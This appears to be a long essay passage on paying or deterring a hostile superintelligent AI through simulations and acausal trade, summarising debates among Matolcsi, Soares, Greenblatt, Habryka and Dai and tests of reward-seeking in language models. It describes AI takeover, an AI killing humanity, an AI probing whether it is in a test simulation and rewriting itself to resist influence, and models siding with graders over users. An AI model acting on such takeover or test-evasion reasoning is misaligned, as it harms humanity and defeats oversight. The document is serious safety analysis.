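Rolf Nelson proposed using this doubt in a 2007 post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined that in 2040 humans would build either a friendly AI or a rogue one. The rogue AI's only goal would be to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it would turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. Someone in 2007 could publicly promise that if humans built the friendly AI, he would later have it recreate the rogue one with the same goal and observations. He would run this copy until it was about to destroy humanity, then switch it off if it went ahead or let it finish the calculation if it rewrote itself to be friendly. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

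Nelson also suggested a vaguer promise. He would ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one.

His example depends on the AI's goal being a calculation, which can be finished and is just as good if it happens in a simulation. A commenter in *How to deter a rogue AI*, a later discussion of the idea, pointed out that an AI that wants paperclips might not count simulated ones. Such an AI could conclude that killing the humans is safe, because it is either in base reality, where it can use the Earth, or in a simulation, where nothing it does affects the number of real paperclips.

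The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses it as one of several ways to control an AI. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly, arguing that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence and has an unknown number of levels. An AI that escaped one simulation would still have reason to doubt that it had reached base reality.

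David Matolcsi's scheme, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, pays in real planets, so it can also appeal to the paperclip maker. It has five steps:

1. Humans who kept control simulate societies that are about to build superintelligent AI. The simulations must fool an AI that is only just able to take over. If computers can't manage this, the humans use real planets with fake stars overhead, where life evolves and builds AI.
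2. When a hostile AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does.
3. The approved behaviour is to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The AI must do this before it becomes much smarter and before it tests whether it is in a simulation.
4. If the AI complies, the humans check that the commitment will last, reveal themselves, and give it ten planets in base reality. It may do what it likes with them, except torture sentient beings.
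5. If the AI harms the humans or starts testing, they stop it. The best it can then expect is a computer to run on.

The timing in the third step protects humans in base reality because an AI there binds itself before it grows confident that its world is real. Its confidence will grow as it spreads through space, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much. Building much smarter successors or colonising space early would count as testing, because either could expose a simulation.

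Matolcsi would also reward partial compliance. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed, but would still give two if it left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone and ran scans of their brains. He would give ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. An AI that chose to let its makers correct its goals would get at least as much as one that took over and then handed power back, so that nobody has a reason to take over just to collect the reward.

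The AI would have to guess most of these terms. Matolcsi doesn't think this is especially hard, because training already requires an AI to predict what will earn a reward.

### What an AI that wants planets would charge

Suppose again that the AI's world has a weight of 0.8 and the survivors' world 0.2, and that the AI values each additional real planet equally. If it spares humans, it gives up one planet in base reality and nothing in a simulation. The survivors run N simulations and give it R planets in each, or N × R in total.

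An updateless AI compares policies using its starting weights. A policy of sparing humans gains it 0.2 × N × R planets and loses it 0.8, so it accepts if the total offered, N × R, is more than four planets. For a given total, the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi agrees that giving such an AI ten planets in each of a million simulations would be the same to it as giving it ten million in one.

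An AI that follows CDT considers only what it will get itself, which is R planets if it is in a simulation. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the odds that it is in one are 0.2 × N to 0.8, so it accepts if 0.2 × N × R is more than 0.8. This is also the updateless AI's condition. Under the minimal version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), running more simulations doesn't make the AI any more confident that it is in one, so it accepts only if it would get more than four planets in each simulation.

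If the AI follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and SIA, the number of simulations, N, counts twice, as the second awakening did in Beauty's bets. More simulations make the AI more confident that it is in one, and it also expects all its copies to choose as it does and collect their own rewards. It accepts if 0.2 × N × N × R is more than 0.8, so the total payment, N × R, must be more than four planets divided by N.

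| How the AI reasons | Minimum total payment, one simulation | Minimum total payment, ten simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 4 planets | 4 planets |
| CDT with SIA | 4 planets | 4 planets |
| CDT with minimal SSA | 4 planets | 40 planets |
| EDT with SIA | 4 planets | 0.4 planets |
| EDT with minimal SSA | 4 planets | 4 planets |

If the survivors can give ten planets in each of ten simulations, they don't have to know which of these AIs they are dealing with, because the total of 100 planets is enough for any of them to accept. Matolcsi favours many simulations for a less formal reason. A young AI may not be an ideal reasoner and may act on whichever explanation of its situation seems most likely. Extra simulations probably take few resources compared with the planets, so he would rather run enough of them to make being in a simulation the most likely explanation.

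Nate Soares thinks the simulations don't change whether the AI should accept if it cares about base reality. Suppose humans keep control in only a billionth of branches but run a trillion simulations there. Under SIA, the AI thinks it is a thousand times as likely to be in a simulation as not. But if the survivors give the AI 100 million planets in total, its return, weighted across branches, is a tenth of a planet for each planet it gives up. An updateless AI would refuse, and so would one that follows CDT and SIA, even though it is almost certain that it is in a simulation.

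The simulated AI needn't be a copy of the real one. Matolcsi imagines an AI in base reality that wants paperclips and another in a simulation that wants corkscrews. Both know that one of them is simulated and that the simulated one will get ten planets if it gives up one, but neither knows which it is. He expects both to give up a planet. Soares objected that an AI should think its world much more likely to have been produced directly by physics than picked by simulators from the vast number they could have simulated. Matolcsi answered that the AI doesn't know which worlds physics produces either. Details such as the strength of gravity or the name of its maker are equally surprising to it on both hypotheses, so they shouldn't persuade it that its world is real.

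### AIs that want something else

For an AI that cares only about its own survival, the chance that it is in a simulation matters much more than the number of planets on offer. Matolcsi's terms give a simulated AI of this type a 100% chance of surviving if it hands over power, 50% if it only spares humans, and at most 25% if it harms them. Suppose that in base reality it has a 99% chance of surviving if it keeps power and a 60% chance if it hands power over. If it follows SIA, its overall chances of survival are:

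| What the AI does | One simulation | Ten simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Harms humans | 84% | 46% |
| Spares humans | 89% | 64% |
| Hands over power | 68% | 89% |

The AI's best option is to spare humans and keep power if there is one simulation, but to hand over power if there are ten. Under minimal SSA, running more simulations would not change the AI's chances from those in the first column.

An AI with a task it can finish, such as Nelson's calculation, is in a similar position. If it is in base reality, it loses almost nothing by leaving one planet alone, but if it is in a simulation, it could lose everything if the simulators switched it off.

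Other AIs might value their own experiences, such as receiving a reward, and weight each by how real it is. Simulators control what happens to their simulated AIs, so the number of simulations matters here too. If such an AI gave simulated experiences a thousandth of the weight of real ones, the survivors would need a thousand times as many simulations to have the same influence. They might do better with the real planets and fake stars, since Matolcsi sees no reason why life there should count for less than life on Earth. Soares thinks a sensible AI of this type would treat the offer as a threat and ignore it, because the survivors would be creating these experiences only to influence it.

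Some AIs might want things that the survivors refuse to give them. If an AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets instead of ten, provided it hunted robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. Other goals might have no acceptable substitute. An AI with such a goal might expect nothing worthwhile from the simulators and kill everyone.

An AI could also use the survivors' ethics to infer that its world is real. An AI whose life was constant misery, and which could never be glad of it, could conclude that people like Matolcsi wouldn't have created it, so it was in base reality. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he doesn't want to create miserable AIs just to prevent that inference.

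### Rival simulators

A commenter on Matolcsi's post noted that a hostile AI that had won could also simulate its own early life, and let the copies that killed their makers carry on undisturbed. If it ran 25 of these simulations for every one that the survivors ran, an AI following SIA would assign only about a 1% chance to being in the survivors' simulation.

Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, so the simulators compete mainly over how much they offer. Some humans would give up many planets to save Earth, whereas an AI with linear returns wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one. This is a good answer for an AI that wants planets. A planet that it gives to a copy with the same goal makes no more paperclips than one it keeps, so it can't beat the survivors' offer by rewarding its own copies. But an AI that wants only to survive may care a great deal about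 which simulators are the most numerous. Matolcsi doesn't know whether such an AI would hand over power or conquer the universe and rescue its own copies. He still expects it to spare humans because it would give up so little by doing so. In the example above, even with only a 1% chance of being in the survivors' simulation, sparing humans would raise its chance of survival by about a quarter of a percentage point.

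Simulators with other goals may want other things from the AI. One commenter suggested that if crows or relatives of crocodiles had evolved to build AI in many other worlds, their descendants might be richer trading partners than humans. Matolcsi answered that no crow ever feared losing to primates and hoped that somebody would one day reward primates for being kind to crows, while some people today do hope that somebody will reward AI for being kind to humans. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, raises the broader possibility that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" set norms that a superintelligence would do well to follow. An AI that took this seriously might try to please the host rather than the survivors, and the host might not care whether humans live on Earth.

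If too many plausible simulators wanted different things, the AI might give up trying to please any of them. Matolcsi thinks this is possible but unlikely, because few other groups have such an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history.

It is also unclear who would run the simulations. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* pointed out that there may be far too many civilisations to simulate them all. Each could simulate only a sample, and might be tempted to benefit from other civilisations' simulations without running any. The reply was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each appears in a million simulations on average. Civilisations could reward only those they see rewarding others. That arrangement might be stable once it exists, but it isn't obvious that civilisations would ever reach it.

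### Whether an AI that accepts can be exploited

Worryingly small offers can influence an AI that follows EDT and SIA. With a million simulations, the smallest total offer it would accept falls to four millionths of a planet, and anyone able to run that many could make a similar offer. One commenter argued that AIs swayed by this kind of argument would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit them first.

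This objection doesn't apply to an AI that accepts only because it expects to gain more planets than it gives up, since that AI isn't being tricked. If an AI is exploitable, every other simulator can exploit it too, and competition would force the survivors to offer more until little of the bargain was left. Matolcsi concedes this, but hopes that human survivors would be the first simulators a young AI thought of, so that it would bind itself to spare humans before it made any worse deals.

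An AI could protect itself by rewriting its code so that it never considered such offers, ideally before it learned anything about the world. Simulators who saw this would gain nothing by making an offer. A commenter in *How to deter a rogue AI* worked out when the rewrite would be worthwhile if the simulators still switched off every AI that ignored them. Suppose Nelson's AI has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it uses the Earth and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If it rewrites itself, it can succeed only in base reality, so its chance of success is 0.99 times its credence that it is in base reality. This is better than 90% only if that credence is above about 91%.

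### Whether the AI would take the argument seriously

In a December 2007 blog post, *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson listed ways an AI could be immune to his proposal. It might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its makers might program it to assume that its world is real, or it might have evolved to act on that assumption because doing so was useful. It might create many copies of itself, or have an explicit goal of never letting anyone influence it through rewards or punishments. Nelson thought that his strategy would probably fail, but that so much was at stake that it might be worth trying.

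Matolcsi also worries that an AI might refuse to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it had never seen. He guesses that such an AI wouldn't manage a complicated takeover, but he isn't sure, since some people are shrewd at politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously. Another commenter thought the approach depended on an AI sharing human confusions about self-locating uncertainty, and expected that by default these arguments wouldn't bother it.

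The AI might accept the argument and still kill many people. Matolcsi doubts that losing part of a ten-planet reward would stop it from using weapons of mass destruction if they made it more likely to defeat its rivals.

### What tests of language models can tell us

Researchers can ask existing models how they would choose in problems like Newcomb's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It uses multiple-choice questions about such problems to measure how similar two models are, based on how often they give the same answer. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so 40% agreement would show very little similarity.

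Some questions are about the model's own attitude, such as whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Others test whether the model can work out what follows from a problem. In one of these, Alice is about to play a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and the question is whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the second box in this game contains a million dollars only if the predictor expects the player to take just that box on seeing the money.

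Whether Alice should buy the mask depends on which decision theory she follows. If she follows EDT and can see the million, she will take both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind would no longer give her any useful evidence. A good predictor therefore leaves the second box empty. If she wears the mask, she will take only the second box and should expect to find the million in it, so the mask is well worth buying. If she follows UDT, she doesn't need the mask, because she would take only the second box even if she could see the money. If she follows CDT, she would take both boxes with or without the mask. An AI deciding whether to avoid finding out what its trading partner did faces a similar problem, so a model that can't solve this one would probably also misjudge an acausal deal.

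Other questions are less informative. One asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks when a single gene causes both. The question set classes this as a question about attitudes, but followers of CDT and EDT should both answer no, since they disagree about what to do, not about what causes what.

High agreement between two models doesn't show that their choices depend on each other either. Two models that both solve the sleep-mask problem will give the same answer because it is correct.

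Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also provide some evidence about whether models try to please whoever rewards them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. An AI with this tendency might treat simulators as one more grader, which is roughly what Matolcsi hopes for. But the graders in these experiments represented a process that had shaped the model. Simulators have never rewarded the model, and it would have to infer their existence from an argument.

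Testing the offer itself would be harder. As *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains, behavioural tests of this kind depend on giving a model false beliefs about its situation, usually by training it on invented documents. For Matolcsi's scheme, researchers would have to convince a model that it had taken over the world but leave it unsure whether that world was real. If it then killed the humans, that could mean either that it rejected the argument or that it never believed the story. Researchers could instead write the first few lines of the model's reasoning and let it continue, but this works badly if the model does its important reasoning without putting it into words.

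A model that accepts in a test gives up nothing, and it may just be giving the answer it predicts the researchers want. A hostile AI would be deciding what to do with a planet it could actually use. It would probably be far more capable than the model in the test, might have different goals, and could have changed its own decision theory since training.

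## Pricing one proposal: paying a hostile AI elsewhere to spare its makers

In the planet deal, surviving humans give a hostile AI ten planets for sparing one. David Matolcsi, who proposed the deal in September 2024, made those numbers up for illustration. The number of planets actually needed depends on what the AI loses by leaving humans alive, how many branches contain survivors who can make the trade, and what else the survivors want to do with their resources.

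### The hopes that Soares rebutted in 2022

Matolcsi was answering *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some people had hoped that an AI following UDT or a similar theory would leave humanity a few stars, because such agents cooperate. Soares argues that they cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such an AI defects, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the AI's. Humans who release an AI without knowing what it will do are in the same position as the rock, because their move doesn't depend on the AI's either.

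Humans could keep the AI locked up and release it only if it promises them half the universe. They would then need to tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't. If they guess that the odds are even, they may decide that a quarter of the universe, on average, is better than waiting for another lab to release something worse. But they would also release an AI that plans to break its promise, and that AI would make twice as many paperclips because it would keep the whole universe. Soares thinks that anyone who understood the AI well enough to do better than guess could probably build one that shared human goals.

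He doesn't think simulations help either. People with today's computers couldn't fool a superintelligence, which could test whether it was simulated by setting itself problems that only a very powerful computer can solve. They could promise to run simulations later, in the half of the universe that the AI leaves them, and reward the simulated AIs for their generosity. But an AI that gives up half and gets a hundredth back ends up with 0.51 universes of paperclips, compared with 1 if it keeps everything.

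The smallest hope Soares considers is for a single star, which is about 2⁻⁷⁵ of everything a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. That fraction equals the chance of 75 fair coins all landing heads. Soares thinks an AI that studied its makers closely could conclude there was an even smaller chance that their decision to release it had depended on whether it would repay them.

He also doubts that kind aliens would trade with the AI to get half a universe back for us, since they could do more good elsewhere with the same resources. Some might trade for a star for us, or for the AI's stored scans of human brains, but he says they would do it out of compassion, not because of decision theory.

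When a commenter asked about nearby quantum branches where humans had kept control, Soares saw little reason for those humans to trade with the AI. If they gave up half a universe to paperclips in exchange for half a universe of happy people, they would only get what they could have had in their own branch. Another commenter preferred a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including loved ones, to a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. People with such preferences get diminishing returns from additional resources, so they could gain by trading some for safety in other branches.

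Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Soares that decision theory won't get humans a large share of the universe. But he objects that the essay doesn't refute the more modest claim that a hostile AI might spend between a trillionth and a millionth of its resources on the people alive when it takes over.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, have since extended the argument to small amounts. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two superintelligences might make deals this way. Humans can't read an AI's mind, just as a used-car buyer can't tell a working car from a wreck, so the AI has no reason to keep even a promise to them that would take little to keep.

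This is a strong objection to a deal between an AI and the humans who release it. It is much weaker against Matolcsi's proposal, because the survivors would have superintelligent help in predicting what the AI does. The AI would still have difficulty predicting the survivors.

### What the AI loses by sparing humans

The smallest thing the AI would give up is the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compares leaving a gap for this light to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't hand over. This is a good argument against expecting the light as a gift, but the survivors in Matolcsi's proposal offer the AI something in return.

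If sparing humans delayed the AI's expansion into space, it would lose far more from the delay than from leaving them sunlight. The fastest way to start colonising space may be to turn the whole Earth into factories, which would make it uninhabitable. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, and Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that waiting a year loses about three of them, or one part in five billion of those reachable. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that is nearly 10,000 stars a second, so ten planets wouldn't make up for even a one-second delay.

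If aliens are also expanding, they will take whatever the AI is too late to reach. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, they would already have conquered Earth. He therefore estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the territory it could otherwise take. This estimate is rough, since an AI that met aliens halfway in every direction would lose about three parts in 100 million.

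He isn't sure that the AI would lose a year. The AI would be wise to think for a long time before launching probes it might not be able to control, and it could build its first factories on Mars. If it does care about delay, he would find out how much it expects to lose and promise it considerably more. He thinks people could easily raise one part in ten million of humanity's resources for this. If everyone alive today got an equal share of the universe, 80 people could cover one part in 100 million by giving up their entire shares.

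Greenblatt told Matolcsi that the survivors should offer between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources. A year later, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimated that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimated that the AI would give up well under a billionth of everything that AIs will eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and keeping them only as computer emulations might take about a trillionth.

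These estimates assume the AI has already taken over. Greenblatt thinks it would take much more than a ten-millionth to change how an AI takes over, since killing people may help it succeed. If sparing them lowers its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the AI loses a thousandth of everything it hoped to get, which is 10,000 times as much as a ten-millionth. The AI would also lose far more by sparing people if it is racing other AIs, because one that waits a month might lose most of its share to a rival. The same is true if it values resources much less the later it gets them.

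Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that leaving humans alive would be bad for the AI mainly because it could threaten the AI's victory. In each extra year before the AI leaves Earth, somebody could build a second hostile AI, or an asteroid could hit.

These losses determine how common survivors have to be. At full dependence, the AI gains if the survivors' share of the branches, divided by its own, exceeds the fraction of resources it loses divided by the fraction it receives. Suppose the survivors give one part in ten million, the top of Greenblatt's range.

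| What sparing humans costs the AI | Fraction of its resources | Smallest survivors' share |
|---|---|---|
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | 0.017% |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | 0.2% |
| A year's delay, with aliens expanding | 1 in 100 million | 9% |
| A 0.1-point lower chance of taking over | 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% |

A payment of this size could plausibly persuade an AI that had already won to accept a delay, but it has almost no chance of changing how the AI fights. A smaller payment might still buy something, though perhaps not much. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that if humans had only a small chance of winning, they might buy a year of survival rather than a billion years.

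### What the survivors can afford

Soares doubts that humanity survives in enough branches to pay. His threshold is a surviving share of 2⁻⁷⁵, at which everything the survivors own would buy the losers one star.

The threshold is much higher if the survivors must also pay for a year's delay, which costs one part in five billion, or about 2⁻³². Survivors in fewer than one in five billion branches couldn't pay this even with everything they had, and survivors in one branch in a billion would need a fifth of what they had. Matolcsi accepts that a share of one in a billion would make it hard to buy humans' physical survival if this delayed the AI by a year. If emulations cost a trillionth, the same survivors could save people as emulations for a thousandth of what they had, although Matolcsi would pay much less for this.

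The number of survivors depends on how far back their history may differ from ours. People whose branch split off just before the takeover would remember everything we remember and would care about us the most, but by then the AI is almost certain to win, so hardly any of them survive. More people survive in branches that split off decades or centuries ago, but they have far more lost populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

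Soares thinks people are very particular about who counts as themselves. He once watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and feel sad that a different person, in the other branch, would get to eat it.

Suppose that one branch in a billion contains a competent civilisation, and that in nearly all the others, an AI has destroyed the civilisation that built it. Each competent civilisation could pick one of the destroyed civilisations at random and spend a millionth of its resources on it. Averaged over the branches, each destroyed civilisation would receive 10⁻¹⁵ of the reachable universe. That is roughly 40 million stars, but a year's delay would lose 200,000 times as much.

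### How much a small change can do

Matolcsi and Greenblatt argued that the survivors' share must be far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Tiny physical differences affect which sperm meets which egg, so if a few quantum events had gone differently decades ago, different people could have been born in place of many who now work on AI safety, including Soares. If all the quantum events of the last 50 years could change humanity's chances by only 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's birth can't have changed them by more than that. Matolcsi said that in that case Soares would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

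Greenblatt supposed that Soares is 35 and that his existence lowers the risk of takeover by one in ten billion. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like him was born, so one event can change the odds by vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For a branch that split off only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined ten events that change the weather or someone's health and so give Soares an extra week of work. Over a 20-year career, that week would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion. He added that even if one branch in ten billion survived, the survivors would be in a weak position to trade.

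Soares agreed that 75 quantum events would very likely have been enough 50 years ago. His best guess was that it would take more than 75 today if Earth is as doomed as it looks to him, but he hadn't thought about it in detail. He also said he works for the sake of worlds where his choices still matter.

That partly answers the argument about bed nets. The value of his work is an average over everything that might be true about alignment. That value could come almost entirely from worlds where the outcome is close, even if survivors are extremely rare in the worlds where humans lose. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument mixed the two and that he didn't know how to state it exactly. The argument therefore shows that the average share is well above 2⁻⁷⁵. But as the earlier comparison between easy and hard alignment showed, an AI that has learned that alignment was hard will use the share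 in hard worlds.

### An insurance pool with alien civilisations

If too few humans survive, aliens might help to pay. Young civilisations throughout the universe may face the same danger without yet knowing how well they will cope. Greenblatt's example has three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Each planet's inhabitants would pay up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If all three agree that the planets that keep control will pay the AIs on the planets that lose it, everyone survives unless all three lose control, so each planet's chance of being wiped out falls from 50% to 12.5%.

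Greenblatt thought it conservative to assume that evolved species control 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of their share on this. That is one part in 100 million overall, enough to compensate an AI for a year's delay even on Matolcsi's higher figure.

Matolcsi liked this version and said he would now present his own proposal as insurance. A young civilisation also doesn't know how large its universe is compared with others, so he hoped those in large universes would pay to save those in small ones. Greenblatt doubted this part, because saving people in a world with more weight should cost more.

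Soares objected that competent civilisations would refuse to join, because by the time a civilisation can pay, it can also see that it was never in much danger. For them, insuring a civilisation that is in danger would be like selling cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour.

Greenblatt replied that this is counterfactual mugging with the difficulty of alignment in place of the coin or the digit of pi. A ten-year-old who doesn't know whether he will take up smoking would be glad to join the pool. An agent that follows UDT should keep to the policy it would have wanted before it found out. Soares compared this to a contract that is void if you read the fine print, and thought a sensible civilisation would be suspicious of it. Such a civilisation might also have better uses for its insurance budget. For example, if a small group of rogues might once have launched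 an AI too early, it could pay the AI they would have built.

The pool is also worth much less if its members tend to fail together. In the example with three planets, suppose all three succeed if alignment is easy and fail if it is hard. Everyone's chance of dying is then 50% again, because whenever one planet needs a payment, no other planet can make it. Soares thinks this is a serious possibility, because alignment may be something that a much wiser civilisation could manage but that Earth, and any aliens who look about as capable as us, could not.

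Greenblatt asked him to imagine all the civilisations that seem about as competent as ours. Even if alignment turned out to be harder than in 90% of the cases Greenblatt considers possible, he would expect more than 0.1% of these civilisations to keep control, and he thinks that would easily be enough to rescue the rest. This seems right if keeping control requires a year's delay and luck or politics has some influence on the outcome. The argument fails if no civilisation of that kind can solve alignment.

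The pool's offer must also beat other offers. An AI in another branch that wants staples might make paperclips for this AI in return for staples here, and it may have more resources than the pool. Even if this AI accepts the pool's offer, the aliens might not ask for what we would want. Soares imagines them giving each human freedom and a supply of wishes, which many humans would not survive.

Matolcsi and Soares disagree about how much our own choice matters. Matolcsi argued that our deciding to pay for others is evidence that others will pay for us, so our decision is partly what saves us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child's decision may resemble the firefighter's, but the child deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue. In the terms of the acceptance rule,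 Soares thinks the dependence between our choice and the aliens' choice is close to zero, in which case we would be relying on a gift from them.

Another participant guessed that if humans lose control and nothing requiring fewer resources saves them, some kind of insurance trade has about a 30% chance of doing so.

### What Soares withdrew and what he kept

One of Soares's objections was that distant survivors wouldn't know whom to pay. They would have to distinguish the human civilisations that really arose and lost to AI from a far larger number that only look plausible. He compared this to a box of gas that started in one corner and spread out long ago. You can easily describe an arrangement of the gas that looks right today, but almost none of those arrangements would return to the corner if you ran time backwards.

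Suppose the survivors' best guess leaves 50 bits of uncertainty, so that only one payment in 2⁵⁰ reaches an AI that exists. If the survivors exist in only one branch in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰, the two factors multiply to 2⁻⁸⁰, which is too little to buy a star. Soares thought 1,000 bits was quite plausible.

Matolcsi proposed a bet and a panel of judges. While the two were privately working out what they disagreed about, he convinced Soares that the objection was wrong, because the hostile AI can't tell which civilisations are real either. The survivors could also wait until a species in their own region of space was about to build a hostile AI, and use that AI as their sample. Soares called his own argument "straightforwardly incorrect", so they never needed the judges. Without the 50 bits, if survivors in one branch in a billion gave everything they had, they could offer almost 40 trillion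 stars.

Soares kept his view that the scheme amounts to an AI selling its makers to aliens. A superintelligent civilisation that finds a hostile AI nearby can get the same result without having to hide and test it, by offering one star for the humans and a second as payment. Soares therefore thinks we should expect a strange future more than a pleasant one, because the buyers may want humans for reasons of their own. People who say they would rescue aliens rarely add "but only if those aliens would have rescued us", so their motive looks like kindness rather than trade. He did concede that he had been wrong to imply that the share of aliens who would pay because of an agreement is vanishingly small.

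The concession doesn't change the number of survivors. It only keeps them from losing most of their money looking for the right AI.

### What the deal would change

Habryka accepts that such trades could work, but he sees them as a multiplier on humanity's success. The amount humans have to trade is proportional to the number of branches in which they keep control, so they have nothing to trade if they keep control in none. The work that would make the future go best without trade is therefore still the best work with it, and the possibility of trade gives nobody a reason to work on something else today. He also isn't sure that survivors should use their resources this way, since they could recreate Earth in their own universe with fewer resources.

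Matolcsi agrees that preventing a takeover comes first, but disagrees about what happens to people if prevention fails. He considers the proposal a strong argument against the claim that there is a more than 80% chance AI will kill literally everyone. It annoys him when people tell parents that their children will die, but say they wouldn't spend a hundred-millionth of humanity's future resources to prevent it.

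Habryka replied that "everyone you know dies" gives ordinary listeners a more accurate picture than a story about trades between branches. He also thinks that concentrating on a few billion deaths is misleading, because losing humanity's whole future is so much worse.

Both can be right, because a payment of one part in ten million could greatly reduce the chance of extinction and still leave the AI with practically the whole universe in the branches where it wins. Greenblatt holds both views. In Redwood Research's 2025 notes, he says most people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, but he argues that high estimates are implausible.

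He estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them a little or because someone would pay it to. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have a sufficient motive. He doesn't say how much of that 70% comes from acausal trade. The motive would mainly protect people from the AI's later industrial expansion, and many could still die in the takeover itself.

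A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions gave very different estimates. The reader put the chance that human survivors in other branches would supply the motive at about 1%, because he expects survivors to be rare in any case where we lose. He put the chance that aliens would supply it at 5–10%, counting both acausal trade and aliens the AI might actually meet. Their kindness would need to be unusually specific, such that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, also writing in 2025, still predicted that a superintelligence would kill humanity whatever deals it had made when it was young.

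### Whether trade makes a hostile AI's future better

Earth would be a tiny part of what the AI controlled. Greenblatt has suggested that the rest might have some value too, perhaps half from acausal trade and half from what the AI wanted to create. Wei Dai asked why Greenblatt assumed that either half was positive. Dai's best guess is that a universe under an unaligned AI would be worse than nothing, partly because he gives some weight to ethical views that prioritize preventing suffering.

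Part of the disagreement is about threats. Dai worries that agents will race to commit before others do, and then carry out threats against those who don't give in. He also thinks there may be AIs elsewhere that others can manipulate without causal contact. An unaligned AI would try to exploit them, in competition with civilisations whose values he prefers.

Greenblatt is more optimistic, because carrying out a threat wastes resources. He also thinks an agent can avoid most of the danger by resolving to act as if it had always followed whatever commitment policy it later judges reasonable. He doubts extortion would ever capture more than 5% of usable resources, and guesses that trade might add about 10% of the value of our universe, but he is wildly uncertain about both figures.

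Greenblatt and Dai also differ on how bad things could get. Greenblatt guesses that the worst possible use of a given amount of computing power is about five times as bad as the best is good. But he expects an AI pursuing its own goals to produce mostly things that are neither good nor bad, and little close to the worst case. Dai thinks the best and worst uses may differ in magnitude by much more than a factor of five.

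Dai's most general argument is that our universe may be so small a part of everything that a civilisation matters mainly through its acausal influence on the rest. He expects an aligned civilisation to influence the rest for the better and an unaligned AI to influence it for the worse, and that harm could far outweigh any good that trade did in our universe.

Greenblatt replied that distant agents respond to us only as much as they care about what happens here. If our universe is a small part of what matters to them, our influence on them is small. He agreed that trade could still account for most of the value or harm if civilisations care about very different universes. His reply limits how large the AI's influence could be, but it doesn't address Dai's claim that the influence would be harmful.
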